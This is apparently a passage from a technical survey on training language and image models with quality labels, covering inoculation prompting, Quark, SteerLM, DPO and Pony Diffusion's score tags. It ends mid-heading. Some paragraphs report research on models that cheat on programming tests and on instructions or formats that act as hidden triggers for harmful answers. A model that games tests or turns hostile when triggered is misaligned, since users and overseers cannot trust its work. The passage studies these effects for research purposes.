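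Rathi and Radford mainly compare their method with ordinary training and with methods that try to erase knowledge afterwards, so their results are only indirect evidence about labels. The results weaken the case against filtering, since much of the harm that Korbak and colleagues found may have come from discarding whole documents. But medical text is easy to remove because medicine has its own vocabulary. Insults often consist of ordinary words, and a filter that removed those words everywhere would also remove a lot of harmless text.

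### A tag for harmful passages

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored the safety of web text used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning token at random positions in the unsafe passages only, at a rate of 5 per cent of their length. Rates of 3 and 10 per cent worked less well.

The user doesn't request anything. Instead, the program that generates the text watches for the warning:

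1. It extends several candidate texts by one token each, in several ways.
2. For each extended text, it computes the probability that the model would produce the warning token next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the likeliest of the remaining texts and repeats the process.

The label works as a detector inside the model. This takes extra computation, but the check continues throughout the answer, whereas a label at the start can lose its influence as the text gets longer.

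Maini and colleagues also rewrote unsafe text in an educational style, and added refusals and moral lessons based on the worst of it. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics to see whether harmless further training would weaken the safety training. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

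| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Complete method, including tags | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But the safest text is also a smaller, narrower collection, which could have weakened the model in other ways.

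The tags are introduced only at the last step, and the search at generation time presumably accounts for part of that gain. A direct test of labelling against removal would compare training on the safest text alone with training on the same text plus the tagged unsafe text, keeping everything else the same.

When the tags appeared only during instruction training, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8 per cent when the tags appeared in pretraining. This agrees with the result on late labels. But the 8 per cent figure matches the one for the complete method, so part of the difference may come from the rewritten text.

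### The model can still write it

The main objection to labelling is that the model still learns the whole collection, including the bad text, although an earlier section counted this as an advantage. Suppose 5 per cent of the sentences in the data are bad and a model has learned the labels perfectly. It produces no bad sentences when the label is "good", 5 per cent when the label is missing, and only bad sentences when the label is "bad". A software error that drops the label therefore restores the original rate. Anyone who learns the label, guesses it or trains the model further may be able to bring back the bad text.

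Removal is much harder to reverse than labelling. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to restore medical ability in models that had lost it. A model trained with the medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Labelling isn't meant to erase anything, so a labelled model should be at least as easy to restore as one treated with RMU.

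One reply is to make the label impossible for users to type. If the label is a special token, the operator's software can insert "good" in front of every request, block "bad" in the output, and treat anything that looks like a label in the user's message as ordinary text. This protects the label only while the model runs on the operator's computers. Once the model's parameters are public, anyone can supply the token directly. Even on the operator's computers, the rest of the prompt, such as an angry argument that someone pastes in, can still weaken the label's effect.

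A second reply is that a model needs to have seen bad text to recognise it, whether it is flagging insults for a moderator or reviewing code. The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent in the table fits this argument, and Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at telling whether new text was toxic.

Rathi and Radford's own results show that recognition doesn't always require this. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose medical tokens were replaced during training refused medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But models trained on filtered data had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, and relying on familiarity would fail for toxicity,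 where the words are familiar and only their use is bad. The model trained on document-filtered data did poorly even on medicine, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The better choice therefore depends on why the text is undesirable. If it contains information that the model must not have, such as how to make a weapon, removal is safer, because labelling leaves the information in the training data. If the fault is in how the text is written, as with rudeness or untidy code, labelling is more attractive, because an occasional lapse does less damage and the examples help the model recognise the fault. This is especially true when good and bad text use the same words.

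### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes every training example has the same fault, so a developer can't separate the good examples from the bad. Two groups independently found a way to use labels in this case. In separate papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the training examples an instruction to produce the fault, then leave the instruction out when they use the trained model.

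Tan and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learns both habits. But if each training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English when the instruction is absent, often still in capitals. If the training instruction is about capitals instead, the model later answers in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

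In a second experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish answers produced a model that reliably answered in French. This is conditional training with an undesirable label, because the instruction marks the unwanted half of the data and is left out when the model is used.

The mechanism is the same when every example includes the instruction. Training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. If the instruction already leads the model to predict a Spanish answer, training does little to make it answer in Spanish without the instruction. The model learns what to write given the instruction, just as a model trained with quality labels learns what to write given "bad".

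Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula. Let T* be how strongly the training data show a trait, and T_s how strongly the original model shows it when given the instruction. After training, the trait changes in ordinary use by

k · (T* − T_s)

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the original model scores 10 for flattery in ordinary use and 80 when told to flatter, and that the training data score 90. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the model to 90. With the instruction, and with k equal to 1, training adds only 90 − 80 = 10 points, so the model ends at 20.

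Unlike such an instruction, a new token has no meaning at first, so in the formula the original model scores 10 with or without it, and training adds the full 80 points. Tan and colleagues found that putting a meaningless string on every example gave no protection. A "bad" token gets its meaning from the contrast with text labelled "good", so the developer has to know which text is which, whereas a plain English instruction already has a meaning and only requires the developer to know what the fault is.

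Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four faults: cheating on programming tests, flattery, toxic replies, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the cheating experiment, every training example was a program written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still wrote correct programs more often than before training. They suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat.

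The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that produces the fault most strongly, as the formula implies. In the four settings where they could test this rule, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the fault and how well it protected against it after training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

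The retained-capability objection applies here too. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, the method made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misbehaviour can also return when nobody asks for it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on programs with hidden security flaws, a kind of training that can make a model give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training with an instruction to be malicious largely prevented such answers when they tested the model without any instruction. But some harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful, brought them back.

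A model can learn to treat the format of bad examples as a label, even if nobody intended it as one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and 20 per cent flawed programs. The model then gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the instructions asked for the answer in a format resembling the programs.

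The risk can be smaller when the model itself wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models normally train on their own answers. To imitate this, they trained GPT-4.1 on trivia answers written under an instruction to get them wrong. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction after training led GPT-4.1 to give harmful replies to 21.6 per cent of unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite instructions had no visible effect. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

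## Fine-tuning a language model on rated answers

Fine-tuning takes far less text than pretraining, often about a hundred thousand answers, so people or a reward model can rate every one. Developers can train on a fixed set of rated answers, or have the model write new answers, rate those and train again. Using a fixed set is much cheaper, but repeated rounds can change the model more.

### Three uses of the same scores

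In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared filtering, reward-weighted regression and conditional training on an 8-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. They trained a reward model on public comparisons, used it to score about 100,000 existing answers, and rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Filtering kept only the answers that scored above 0. Reward-weighted regression kept all the answers and multiplied the loss on each by exp(R/5), where R is its score. Conditional training wrote each answer's score as a decimal number just before the answer.

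They also trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and another network, called the critic, predicts the score. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. The algorithm limits the size of each update because a large one can ruin the model.

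GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 questions from two public test sets, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Method | Vicuna questions | MT-bench questions | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

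Conditional training and PPO performed about equally well, each scoring higher on one test set. A manual ranking of the answers also put these two on top, although it placed filtering above the starting model. Reward-weighted regression probably did poorly because it gave bad answers too much weight and had no labels to distinguish them from good ones. With the division by 5, an answer that scores 2.5 counts only 2.7 times as much as one that scores −2.5, and the 100,000 answers included the losing side of many comparisons.

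PPO took 11 times as much computation, partly because the model had to write 100,000 new answers during training and partly because four networks had to exchange data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't fully optimised their PPO system, so optimising it further would narrow the gap.

The manual ranking measured how rich, clear and friendly an answer was, but not whether it was true. In one published example, the models were asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditionally trained model said about 200 million, and the PPO model said 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the first answer 9 and the second 7, and praised the first for its detail. A tie on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

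### A worse answer beside a better one

Ordinary conditional training shows the model one answer at a time. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers to the same prompt into one training sequence, with words that say which is better. With the frog sentences from earlier, a sequence would be:

```
Write a sentence about a frog. Bad: The frog was green and it was a frog. Good: The frog waited for the heron to blink, and was gone.
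```

The model learns to predict the answers but not the words "Bad" and "Good", which the developer masks. At generation time the user supplies the prompt and "Good:", with no bad answer. The format resembles Branwen's sorted lists, except that the worse answer can come first, so the model can learn how to improve on it.

The two answers in a comparison are often similar, so the model can reduce its loss by copying phrases from the first answer into the second. Liu and colleagues counter this by hiding a random share of the earlier tokens, up to 5 per cent, during training. The sequences are also longer, so training takes more compute.

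They fine-tuned models on human comparisons of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions. Seventy-five hired raters then compared the results with those of other methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the remainder were ties:

| Opponent | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: opponent | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
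| Fine-tuning on good answers only | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional training, one answer at a time | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Chain of Hindsight beat all three. Ordinary conditional training and RLHF did about equally well against it, which matches the tie Hu and colleagues found. But on summaries, RLHF did hardly better than fine-tuning on the good answers alone, which suggests the RLHF model was weak, even though Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO for the best possible results. The win over reinforcement learning therefore needs confirmation from another group.

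The wording of the feedback made little difference. Raters compared a model trained with fuller phrases, such as "a good summary", with one trained only on binary feedback, and judged 74 per cent of the pairs to be ties. Model size mattered more, as the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with plain fine-tuning, while larger models did better with it.

### Several scores at once

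A single score mixes qualities that a user may want to set separately. A game developer might want a villain whose lines are well written and rude, for example. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, therefore gave each answer seven scores from 0 to 9, for quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to read a prompt and an answer and write the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". This attribute prediction model learns from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people rated.
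2. Use it to score all the training data, including 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings. It also replaces the human scores in Open Assistant, which evens out the differences between harsh and lenient raters.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model to write each answer given the prompt and the scores.
4. Ask this model for answers with a quality of 9, in many combinations with the other scores. Score the new answers with the attribute prediction model, and fine-tune again on the scores they actually got.

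In the fourth step, an answer generated with a target score of 9 but rated 6 becomes a training example of a 6. This relabelling is the hindsight principle of upside-down reinforcement learning. The step adds one round of new answers to an otherwise fixed training set.

On the 80 Vicuna questions, GPT-4 gave a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model 104 per cent of ChatGPT 3.5's total score. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF got 94 per cent. These models differ in pretraining, size and fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In the same table, a LLaMA model without RLHF got 93 per cent, which shows that the test barely distinguishes between alignment methods when the base model is the same.

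A SteerLM model may also give answers that do not match the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training does not enforce this match, and describes SteerLM 2.0, whose training does. The developer samples several answers from the original SteerLM model, estimates how well each matches the requested scores, and adjusts the model towards the ideal conditional distribution with a loss based on the KL divergence. SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels remain in use, for example as a baseline for Castillo and colleagues' own method of control.

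### Quark, one round after another

Quark makes the repetition central. Lu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, less likely to continue a prompt with something toxic. The procedure was as follows:

1. The original model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts, many of which tend to provoke toxic text.
2. A scorer, Google's Perspective API, rates every continuation, and both go into a pool.
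3. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal groups. Each group has its own token, from r₁ for the most toxic to r₅ for the least.
4. The model trains on examples from all five groups in equal numbers, with the group's token in front of the prompt.
5. The current model writes new continuations with r₅ in front of every prompt. These join the pool, and the procedure returns to step 2.

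For a prompt x, a continuation y and a group k, training maximises

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ D(p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t, r_k))

where the sum runs over the tokens of y, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the one in training and y_<t is the text before token t. The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second is a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It grows when the new model gives little probability to a token that the original would often produce, so it discourages the model from abandoning whole kinds of text. Quark needs no critic.

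Lu and colleagues trained a PPO model for comparison. They generated 25 continuations of each test prompt. Some test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and others came from a collection of story prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
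| Similar prompts: average toxicity of the worst of 25 | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Similar prompts: chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Similar prompts: perplexity | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Story prompts: average toxicity of the worst of 25 | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Story prompts: chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Story prompts: perplexity | 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

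Quark scores better than PPO on every line, but the Perspective API supplied both the training scores and the test scores. Human raters saw less of a difference. On the similar prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 12 per cent of pairs and PPO's less toxic in 12 per cent. On the story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15 per cent of pairs and PPO's in 8 per cent. They found Quark's text more fluent in both settings.

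### Why further rounds help

One round of training can't make any output more than 1/p(label) times as likely as it was before. Further rounds remove this limit because each one starts from the improved model. In the earlier example with outputs A to D, raters gave the top label to 18 per cent of the original outputs, and requesting that label raised the share to 39 per cent. Suppose the developer collects outputs from that request, has the same raters label them by the same standard, and trains a new model on them. Asking the new model for the top label multiplies each probability by p(label | x) a second time, and the share rises to 56 per cent. A third round raises it to 64 per cent and a fourth to 67. The share can't exceed 70 per cent, which is how often raters give the top label to D, the best output.

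After n rounds of ideal conditional training, the model's distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(label | x)ⁿ. This is also the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty when the reward is log p(label | x) and the penalty's weight β is 1/n, so each further round gives the optimum for a weaker penalty. Quark's distribution changes more slowly because Quark keeps old outputs in its data pool and never drops its own KL penalty.

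Repeated rounds also produce answers that the first data set was too small to contain. If an excellent answer has a probability of 1 in 50,000, a set of 10,000 answers will probably not include it. Asking the model for an answer rated in the top fifth can make it up to five times as likely. With the full fivefold increase, the next 10,000 answers would contain it once on average.

The third benefit is that the model gets corrected on the kind of text it produces in use. A model asked for its best work produces text that differs from anything in the original data, and some of that text is bad in new ways that a single round of rating never covers. In Quark, if the model writes a toxic continuation when given the top label, r₅, that continuation goes into a lower group, and the model learns that it doesn't belong under r₅.

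Lu and colleagues tested the value of the rounds directly by changing which model wrote the new continuations and which groups the training used:

| New text comes from | Training uses | Chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All five groups | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Original model | All five groups | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
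| Current model, top token | Best group only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |

When the training text comes only from the original model, the risk of a toxic continuation with the top token is five times as high. Filtering in repeated rounds (last row) removes the most toxicity, but the text becomes much less fluent and less varied, probably because the model memorises its small set of best examples. Keeping the lower groups in the training data is therefore useful here, even though no user will ask for text from them.

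Removing the limit also weakens the protection against reward hacking that a single pass gives, because every additional round further multiplies the probability of any output that the scorer overrates.

### Words in place of tokens

Quark's tokens mean nothing to the model at first. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, kept the procedure and replaced the tokens with words, a method they call ALT. For summaries of Reddit posts the five labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 compared 1,000 summaries from each version with those of an existing PPO model:

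| Method | Average reward-model score | Preferred to PPO | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 67.5 | 116,000 |
| Tokens (Quark) | 3.52 | 36% | 49.4 | 19,000 |
| Words (ALT) | 3.58 | 50% | 46.1 | 19,000 |

The reward model scored Quark higher than PPO, but GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries in nearly two-thirds of cases. A preference for longer summaries can't fully explain this, because the word-labelled model wrote the shortest summaries of all and still matched PPO. Abadal Lloret and colleagues describe only one difference between the last two rows, the change from tokens to words. This is good evidence that words make better labels, at least in fine-tuning, where there is little training data and the model has already learned what "Excellent" means.

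The claim that the method needs about 20 per cent of PPO's data is weaker, because that figure is based on the number of prompts. The model wrote 96 summaries for each prompt, so 19,000 prompts required generating and scoring about 1.8 million summaries. Ten summaries per prompt were used for training.

Quark sorts outputs from all prompts together, so an average summary of an easy post can end up in a higher group than an excellent summary of a difficult one. Abadal Lloret and colleagues instead sorted each post's 96 summaries separately, so that the labels did not depend on how difficult the post was. They found this change crucial for training.

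Abadal Lloret and colleagues report 62 per cent less toxicity than PPO, with the average score for the most toxic of 25 outputs per prompt falling from 0.218 to 0.082. But the PPO score comes from Lu and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the Perspective API. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark's model with the newer version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. Their own model, trained with labels in words instead of Quark's tokens, scored 45 per cent lower than the rescored Quark model.

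In their experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a free-form critique of each summary, and the model trained with these critiques did no better than the one it started from. The critiques sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary.

### Asking for praise

Free-form comments did work a year later, with a better judge. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on math problems and general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano commented on each answer and scored it. The comment went in front of the question, between two special markers, and the model learned to write the answer that the comment described. To get a good answer, the user puts a positive comment in front of the question, such as one saying that the reasoning is clear and the conclusion correct.

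The first stage used a fixed set of answers from the base model. In the second, the model answered new questions that had praise in front of them, and GPT-5-nano commented on the answers. The model then trained on its answers with the new comments. The main comparison was with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, which generates several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano also provided the scores for GRPO, so both methods had the same judge.

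| Training | Mathematics, average of 5 tests | General reasoning, average of 3 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, fixed set | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, then repeated rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On the fixed set, filtering for correct answers did slightly better than training with the comments. Almost all of the gain in mathematics came from the repeated rounds, which brought the comment-trained model level with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Its 0.3-point lead is too small to show that it is the better method. GRPO did better on two of the five mathematics tests, and two of the five are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where a single problem changes the score by more than 3 points.

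Some details weaken the evidence that the comments do as well as GRPO. The score of 38.7 comes from a version that makes four updates for every batch of answers. The default version, which makes one, scored 35.3 on the same tests, below GRPO. The team also describe their method as free of verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct. But to build the fixed set they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, which requires knowing which answers are correct. GRPO's reward was based only on GPT-5-nano's judgments. In mathematics a developer can reward correct answers directly, but the table doesn't include reinforcement learning with that reward.

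The comments have an effect that a reward can't produce. The model from the first stage solved 68.5 per cent of one set of mathematics problems when given praise in advance, and 17.1 per cent when given a comment calling the answer incoherent. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23 to 74 per cent.

The choice of praise matters when training is repeated over several rounds. When some of the praise mentioned concision, the model wrote short answers, GPT-5-nano called them concise, and training on those comments made the next answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues stopped this collapse by removing every comment about length from the praise they asked for. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones as readily as right ones.

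### How labels compare with RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also avoids a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimum of RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / p(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt x. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards counts, so that term cancels:

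P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / p(y₂ | x)))

DPO adjusts the model π until this formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other raises the predicted chance of the recorded choice from 50 to 53 per cent. Training therefore pushes the probability of preferred answers up and that of rejected answers down, relative to the starting model p.

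| | Labels, fixed set | Labels, repeated rounds | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings needed | One score per answer | A scorer for new answers | A reward model | Pairs of answers to the same prompt |
| New answers during training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks during training | One | One or two, and the scorer | Four | Two |
| User can choose the level later | Yes | Yes | No | No |

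Labelling has the fewest data requirements. It can use a star rating on a single answer, whereas DPO needs a second answer to the same prompt. A label also records how good an answer is, not just which of two is better. If both answers to a prompt are terrible, DPO still raises the probability of the less terrible one relative to the other, while labelling marks both as "low". But if the scores come from a reward model, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, someone first has to collect the same comparisons that RLHF needs.

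PPO is the hardest of these methods to run. Hu and colleagues report that a poor choice of settings, even of the random seed, can make the model collapse. Training on a fixed set of labelled answers avoids this because it uses the ordinary training loss. Repeated rounds of training bring back some of the instability, as the shrinking answers show. In the toxicity experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, the KL penalty was important to stop the model from producing harmless gibberish.

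The clearest advantage of labels is that users can control the model's output after training. RLHF and DPO train a model to one standard, and changing that standard requires retraining. A labelled model can write at any level its training data covered, and SteerLM's users can set humour and toxicity separately. The model can also still write at the bad levels, so Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the vectors for the tokens that mark the most toxic groups before a public release.

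The evidence favours neither labels nor PPO on the highest score each can reach. Conditional training matched PPO in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues matched GRPO using comments. Quark beat PPO on toxicity, as scored by the measure Quark was trained on, but lost to PPO on summaries. There is less evidence on DPO. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained a dialogue model with word labels for 20 rounds. It wrote fewer harmful replies than a publicly available DPO model of the same size and was almost as helpful. However, GPT-3.5 labelled the training data and apparently also judged the replies, which biases the comparison towards the model trained with labels.

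### Why developers mostly use reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues describe learning from numerical rewards as the prevailing standard for alignment and reasoning. The experiments above don't show that higher scores under equal conditions explain its wide use. But the models in the closest comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and a method's advantage can change with model size, as it did for Chain of Hindsight.

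The effort involved helps explain why developers choose reinforcement learning over training on labelled answers. Labelling takes little work when the set of answers is fixed, but the results are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the method tied with PPO. Luo and colleagues found a gain of less than 2 points in mathematics, and Cui and colleagues found similarly small gains in their fine-tuning experiments. To match GRPO, Luo and colleagues had to generate and rate new answers in every round, as reinforcement learning does. A developer who has built the software for that can use it for either method, and so loses little by choosing reinforcement learning.

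Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO also train the model on the one kind of request it will get. For an assistant that should always give its best answer, the ability to request a mediocre one is of little use. In Quark, only a fifth of the training examples carry the top token, and the rest improve answers at the top level only indirectly. When the model writes a bad answer, PPO and GRPO lower that answer's probability directly. Conditional training instead raises the answer's probability under a worse label and relies on later rounds to make it less likely under the best label.

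The growth of training on tasks with checkable answers strengthens this preference. A program that tests code or compares a number with the known solution gives an exact score for every new answer with almost no effort, which suits a method built on repeated generation. But it also reduces the quality label to "correct" or "incorrect", which leaves out finer information, such as whether a proof is elegant or an explanation clear. Luo and colleagues suggest combining checked results with comments like theirs, which can supply this information, and leaving the comment empty where only the checked result is available.

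## Training an image model on scored pictures

A developer can give an image model a quality label either by writing it into the caption, as in "score_9, a grey heron in shallow water", or by turning the score into a vector and feeding it to the network as a separate input.

A written label requires changes only to the captions, and users can type it in their prompts. It reaches the image network through a text encoder, a separate network that turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per token. The image network uses these vectors at every step as it turns noise into a picture. Each vector can depend on the neighbouring words, so the label's effect can vary with the rest of the prompt.

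A score supplied separately from the caption skips the text encoder. In MIRO, Dufour and colleagues convert the number of each score's bin into a fixed pattern of values. A learned layer converts this pattern into a vector the same size as a token's, and the program appends it to the caption's list of token vectors. The same score therefore enters the network as the same vector, whatever the caption. However, the developer has to modify the network, and the user needs software with a control for the score.

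### Early tests

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took its ratings from a chat channel where people used Stable Diffusion, an open image model. A bot made up to four pictures for each prompt, and the user picked one to refine. This gave 25,205 choices by 2,659 people without hired raters.

The team then fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, to predict the choices. On 5,000 of them, the fine-tuned model identified the chosen picture 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for human judges, about 33 per cent for the original CLIP and 26.1 per cent for guessing. Individual taste is hard to predict, and even the fine-tuned model was wrong more than half the time.

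Wu and colleagues used this scorer to label a public collection of generated pictures. For each prompt, they converted the scores of its n pictures into shares that add up to 1. They added the best picture to the training set only if its share was above α/n, where the developer chooses α. For example, if α is 2 and there are four pictures, the best one needs a share above one half. They picked the worst pictures by applying the same rule to the reversed scores, and added "Weird image." to the start of their captions. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both kinds of picture, along with some real images. When generating new pictures, they used "Weird image." as a negative prompt, which is a description that the sampling program steers away from. In their user studies, people preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures.

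Only the bad pictures had a label, so an ordinary prompt already steered the model towards the better ones. If the good pictures are tagged instead, for example with "score_9", the user has to remember to add the tag to the prompt.

The coherence-aware method in *Don't drop your samples!* uses a separate input instead, for its score of how well the caption fits the picture. A CLIP model scored each pair, and a program sorted the scores into eight equal bins and rescaled the bin numbers to run from 0 to 1. The experiment compared this with three other ways of training a model of similar size on the same collection:

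| Training | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the score | 91.9 | 25.96 | 0.222 |
| Loss weighted by the score | 98.3 | 25.15 | 0.155 |
| Three worst bins discarded | 85.8 | 26.52 | 0.233 |
| Score as an input | 69.4 | 26.16 | 0.315 |

FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and coverage estimates how much of the variety of real pictures the model reproduces. Filtering did slightly better at matching prompts, while the score input did much better on realism and variety. Filtering discards pictures with wrong captions, even though they are still good examples of what pictures look like. Weighting the loss did worst, as it had in Hu and colleagues' language-model experiments.

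However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the score input, because the model with that input also used guidance between high and low scores, and the guidance strength differed between rows. FID is also a poor measure of people's preferences. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in FID between the pictures people chose and the ones they didn't.

### Pony Diffusion and score_9

The best-known quality label for images comes from Pony Diffusion, a series of open models for drawing ponies, cartoon animals and anime characters. On its page *Pony Diffusion V6*, the maker, PurpleSmartAI, describes the sixth version as Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) fine-tuned on about 2.6 million images. The developer explains the label in *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*.

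The pictures came from image boards where users had already voted on them, and early Pony models used the votes directly. The votes were biased towards sexual images and favourite characters, and an image's age also affected its total. Scores weren't comparable between sites either, since a score of 100 might put an image in the top 1 per cent on one site and be average on another.

For V6, the developer therefore used the votes only to pick a varied sample of about 20,000 images, then worked alone for weeks to rate them on a scale from 1 to 5. A small network learned to predict the rating from CLIP's numerical summary of a picture. It then scored every image in the collection from 0 to 1. Images above 0.9 got the label "score_9", those between 0.8 and 0.9 got "score_8", and so on.

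That was also the system in version 5, and it had a gap. A user who wanted anything in the top fifth of the scale couldn't ask for it, because "score_8" meant the range from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing higher. For V6 the developer made the labels cumulative. In these two examples, the dots stand for the tags in between:

```
score_9, score_8_up, ..., score_4_up, a pony in the rain
score_8, score_7_up, ..., score_4_up, a pony by a fence
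```

The developer intended "score_8_up" to have its own meaning. But "score_9" always appeared in captions with the same five other tags, so the training data didn't show what each tag meant separately, and the model learned to associate the whole string with good pictures. The developer noticed this only in the second half of a three-month training run, and switching to shorter tags for the remainder had little effect. Users of V6 have to paste in the full string, and PurpleSmartAI warns that "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect.

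A training program could avoid this by giving each image only one of its true tags, chosen at random on each pass through the data. The best images would then appear sometimes with "score_9" and sometimes with "score_8_up", and the model would have to learn each tag from the images shown with it.

The lowest tag in the string is "score_4_up" because the developer left out images with lower scores to save on training. V6 therefore combines labelling with filtering. As a result, users can't do much with the low tags as negative prompts, because the model wasn't trained on the really bad pictures they want to avoid.

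### The tag in V7

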